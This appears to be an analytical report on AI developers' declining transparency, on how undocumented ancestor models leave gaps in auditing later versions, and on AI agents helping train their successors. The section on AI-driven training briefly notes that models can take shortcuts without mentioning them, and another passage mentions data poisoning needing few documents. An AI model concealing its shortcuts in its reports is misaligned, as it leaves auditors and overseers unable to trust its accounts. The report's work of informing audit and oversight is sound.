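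Companies also cooperated less. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 74% of the companies contacted in 2024 submitted a report on themselves, compared with 30% in 2025. These reports contain facts that the companies publish nowhere else, and reports that the researchers had to compile scored about half as much. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024 but not in 2025, so part of the 37-point fall in its score reflects information it stopped giving the researchers.

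Some companies stopped disclosing information they had given about earlier models. AI21 Labs had reported that it trained on 1.2 trillion tokens, and OpenAI had named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider, but in 2025 neither gave the same information about its newer model. Meta stopped describing the stages of its training and what each stage was meant to achieve, which is close to what an auditor of reward signals needs. These cases are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score is. But IBM's score rose by 31 points and Writer's by 16, and the 2025 average was still slightly above the 2023 average of 37.

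No 2026 edition seems to have appeared by early December, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) repeats the 2025 finding. The latest scores therefore cover models that were current in May 2025, such as Claude 4 and Llama 4, and can't show whether disclosure has improved since then.

### Why developers might publish less

Companies most often cite competition as their reason for withholding information. Anthropic said it withheld information on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property. Google argued that rivals could work out its methods by combining figures on computing power and model size with other details. This explanation fits the timing, since AI has become a much larger business, but IBM and Writer also have competitors and disclosed far more. They sell mainly to other businesses, which may ask what data a model was trained on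 before they build on it. IBM also risked less by disclosing, because few rivals at the frontier would want to copy its Granite 3 8B model, which it estimated cost $10 million in total.

Copyright liability is a plausible reason for secrecy about data. A list of sources can become evidence in a lawsuit, and Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement shows how much money is at stake. Wan and colleagues think litigation discourages disclosure, but this is an inference from the companies' incentives. None of the reasons they quote from Google or Anthropic mentions lawsuits, though a company would be unlikely to give that reason publicly. Copyright can't be the whole explanation, because companies also withhold their computing power, energy use and costs. OpenAI was also withholding information before the *New York Times* sued it. Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*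 noted in October 2023 that the company had declined to describe most aspects of GPT-4.

Google also gives security reasons, warning that details of its data could help someone poison the data and that details of a model's design could make reverse engineering easier. The first concern has some basis, since a poisoning attack may need very few documents, but it is a better reason to withhold the crawler's schedule than a list of last year's sources. Eight of the 13 companies, including Google and Anthropic, describe how they protect their weights from theft, at a level of detail that Wan and colleagues consider compatible with security.

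A move from open to closed release limits auditors more directly, because they lose every test that needs the weights. In 2024 the index scored Mistral on Mistral 7B, which anyone could download, and in 2025 on Medium 3, which was available only through an API. Mistral still releases open models, so the change applies only to its flagship. Meta has since moved from the open-weight Llama family to Muse Spark, which it launched as a closed model.

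A developer that stops releasing model weights may still publish training documentation that its open-weight models lacked. Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, and the AI Accountability Lab lists no EU training summary for any Llama model. For Muse Spark, whose weights Meta has not released, the lab lists a summary graded C for transparency and D+ for usefulness.

Later releases within a family may also come with less detailed documentation, especially when a developer relies on what it wrote for the first release. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that Cursor described its training of Composer 2 in a paper and followed the same recipe for Composer 2.5. To understand the newer version, an auditor has to read the older paper and apply a short list of changes. The company did not disclose the additional training data. This approach can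 work if the list of changes is complete, but each further release adds another document the auditor must rely on. Six of the companies in the index, including Amazon, Meta and Mistral, had not published a protocol for numbering and retiring versions.

### How gaps pass from one version to the next

A version can also be hard to audit because earlier models contributed to it. It may inherit their weights, learn from text they generated, or be trained with rewards they assigned. Its record is complete only if the developer has documented the version itself, every model that contributed in one of these ways, and the models that contributed to those.

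Suppose a developer trains an internal model called Draft, keeps no list of its training files, and never releases it. The developer keeps perfect records from then on. An auditor wants to know whether posts from a patients' forum influenced any of the developer's three public versions.

| Model | Its own record | What it takes from earlier models | What the auditor can't rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
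| Draft | None | Nothing | Direct training on the posts |
| Version 1 | Complete | 400,000 example answers written by Draft | Influence through Draft's answers |
| Version 2 | Complete | Version 1's weights | The same influence, carried in the weights |
| Version 3 | Complete | Training text and reward scores from version 2 | The same influence, carried in text or scores |

The developer can truthfully say that it never trained versions 1, 2 or 3 directly on the forum's posts, but it can't rule out that the posts influenced them, because it doesn't know what Draft learned from. Version 3 is the most misleading because it began from new random weights. A comparison of weights would show no link to version 2, so an auditor might take it for a fresh start. If the developer has deleted Draft, better record-keeping now won't reveal what Draft learned from.

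The auditor can still narrow the gap. If the 400,000 answers survive, searching them could reveal posts that Draft copied word for word, but could miss paraphrases. It also matters how the earlier model was used. A model that starts from its weights can inherit anything it learned, whereas a model trained with it as a grader is influenced only by what affects the scores. An undocumented ancestor is therefore a reason to investigate, but it isn't evidence that the forum's posts had any effect.

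Gaps in documentation become more likely as more models contribute to a version. As an illustration, if each model independently had a 90% chance of being fully documented, the chance of a complete history would be 81% (0.9²) for a version with one ancestor, about 66% (0.9⁴) with three, and about 35% (0.9¹⁰) with nine. In practice, a single developer's models probably share the same gaps, so their chances wouldn't be independent.

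GPT-6 Astra is a real example. OpenAI named GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 as sources of its synthetic data. The AI Accountability Lab's lists include a summary for GPT-5.5, but for GPT-5.4 they cover only the small Nano model, and for GPT-5.6 only Luna. OpenAI didn't specify which GPT-5.6 model it used, so an auditor can't tell whether the Luna summary is the relevant one. The sources that OpenAI left unnamed could include an internal model like Draft, which the EU form would not require it to name.

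Composer 2.5 has gaps in the records of both its base model and its training data. Cursor built Composer 2 and Composer 2.5 each directly on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. It trained Composer 2.5 on 25 times as many synthetic tasks as Composer 2 but didn't disclose which model wrote them. An auditor would need Moonshot's records for the base model and the records of the unnamed model that wrote the tasks.

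Even a developer that documents its own work well may be unable to disclose the data behind other models it relied on. Ai2 could publish Olmo 3's data but not the data behind the Chinese models that generated some of it. Ai2 did name those models, so an auditor knows which models' data is missing. Wan and colleagues found that only seven of the 13 companies disclosed which models their flagship derived from. Amazon, Google, Midjourney, Mistral, OpenAI and xAI did not.

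### When AI does the training work

AI models increasingly help build their successors by writing training code, running experiments and choosing between results. A list of weights, data and graders would not capture this work. Barrett (2026), in *AI is now building its own successor*, reported that leading laboratories had made two separate disclosures about it in one week of September. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies often use new models for AI research before releasing them. The model that helped build a successor may therefore be one that no outsider has examined.

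When AI agents help develop a later version, it is harder to establish who made a decision. Suppose an agent tests 40 mixtures of training data, discards 39 and recommends the remaining one, and an engineer approves it after reading a one-page summary. The approval record names the engineer, but the agent made most of the choices. To reconstruct them, an auditor needs the agent's version, its instructions, the results of all 40 tests and the summary the engineer read.

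Automation could also leave better evidence than human work. Engineers often settle questions in conversations that nobody records, whereas software can save everything an agent writes. An auditor still couldn't simply trust the agent's stated reasons, since models can take shortcuts without mentioning them. The developer would also have to decide to keep the logs, and there may be far too many for people to read.

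In October 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, proposed that major developers disclose whether and how extensively they use their own AI to develop new models. PYMNTS's *AI Disclosure Proposal Targets How Models Help Build Their Successors* (2026) describes the aim as giving federal officials a clearer view of AI's progress. The proposal came as a government task force was working out how Washington should deal with developers, according to DiMolfetta's *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI* (2026). An earlier blueprint from the group called for quarterly disclosures built around auditable metrics, including the state of human oversight, and for developers to report any material change within four business days.

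Company-wide disclosures would help officials follow the industry but would be of little use to someone auditing one version. If a developer reported that AI wrote 90% of its training code, the auditor still wouldn't know which model wrote the reward function for that version or who reviewed it. A more useful rule would require developers to keep this information for each training run and produce it on request.

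### Newer versions with better records

Later versions are not always harder to audit. The AI Accountability Lab's lists let readers compare successive models from the same developer. In the table, the first grade is for transparency and the second for usefulness.

| Family | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus (Anthropic) | 4.1, 4.5 and 4.6: no summary found | 4.7, 4.8 and 5: C, D+ |
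| FLUX (Black Forest Labs) | FLUX.2 models: no summary found | FLUX.3: B, C |
| Nemotron (NVIDIA) | Nano 12B v2: C+, C+ | 3 and 3.5 family: B, C+ |
| Apertus (Swiss AI Initiative) | Apertus: A, A+ | v1.5: B+, A+ |
| FIBO (Bria AI) | FIBO: B+, A+ | 1.5: no summary found |
| Gemini (Google) | 3 Pro: C+, C | 3.6 Flash and 3.7 Flash: no summary found |

Anthropic's record is the clearest sign that a legal duty can reverse the trend. All six Opus models came out after the duty took effect in August 2025, so the duty alone did not produce the summaries. Anthropic more likely began publishing them because enforcement was due to start in August 2026, although the lists don't show its reason. The summaries for 4.7, 4.8 and 5 all received the same grades, so there was no further improvement after the first one.

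NVIDIA improved on a document it had already published, but a single summary now covers two generations of Nemotron, so it is less specific to any one version. Apertus slipped slightly but is still among the best documented models. Its developers designed it with the AI Act in mind, and its largest version came first in *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector that scored 39 models on how well their documentation met the Act's criteria. It earned 38 points out of 42, compared with an average of 26.9. Google's Gemma 3 27B scored 31, the same as the older Gemma 2 models.

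Google and Bria AI show the opposite pattern, although the Lab's list of missing summaries is provisional. The table also covers only selected model families, so it can't show how often documentation improves across the industry.

Newer versions are easier to audit in some ways. Apollo Research and METR can now see some internal records at OpenAI and Anthropic that outsiders could not see for most earlier models. The records are also more recent, and the people who made the decisions are more likely to still work at the company.

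A high score on the index doesn't guarantee that a developer has published an EU summary. IBM received the highest score in the index's history for Granite 3.3, but the AI Accountability Lab found no EU summary for Granite 4.0 H, 4.1 or 4.2. Writer earned its 72 points for Palmyra X5, which is also on the Lab's list of models without a summary. Writer's report to the index may contain much of what that summary would have, so an auditor should check it before concluding that the company has disclosed nothing.
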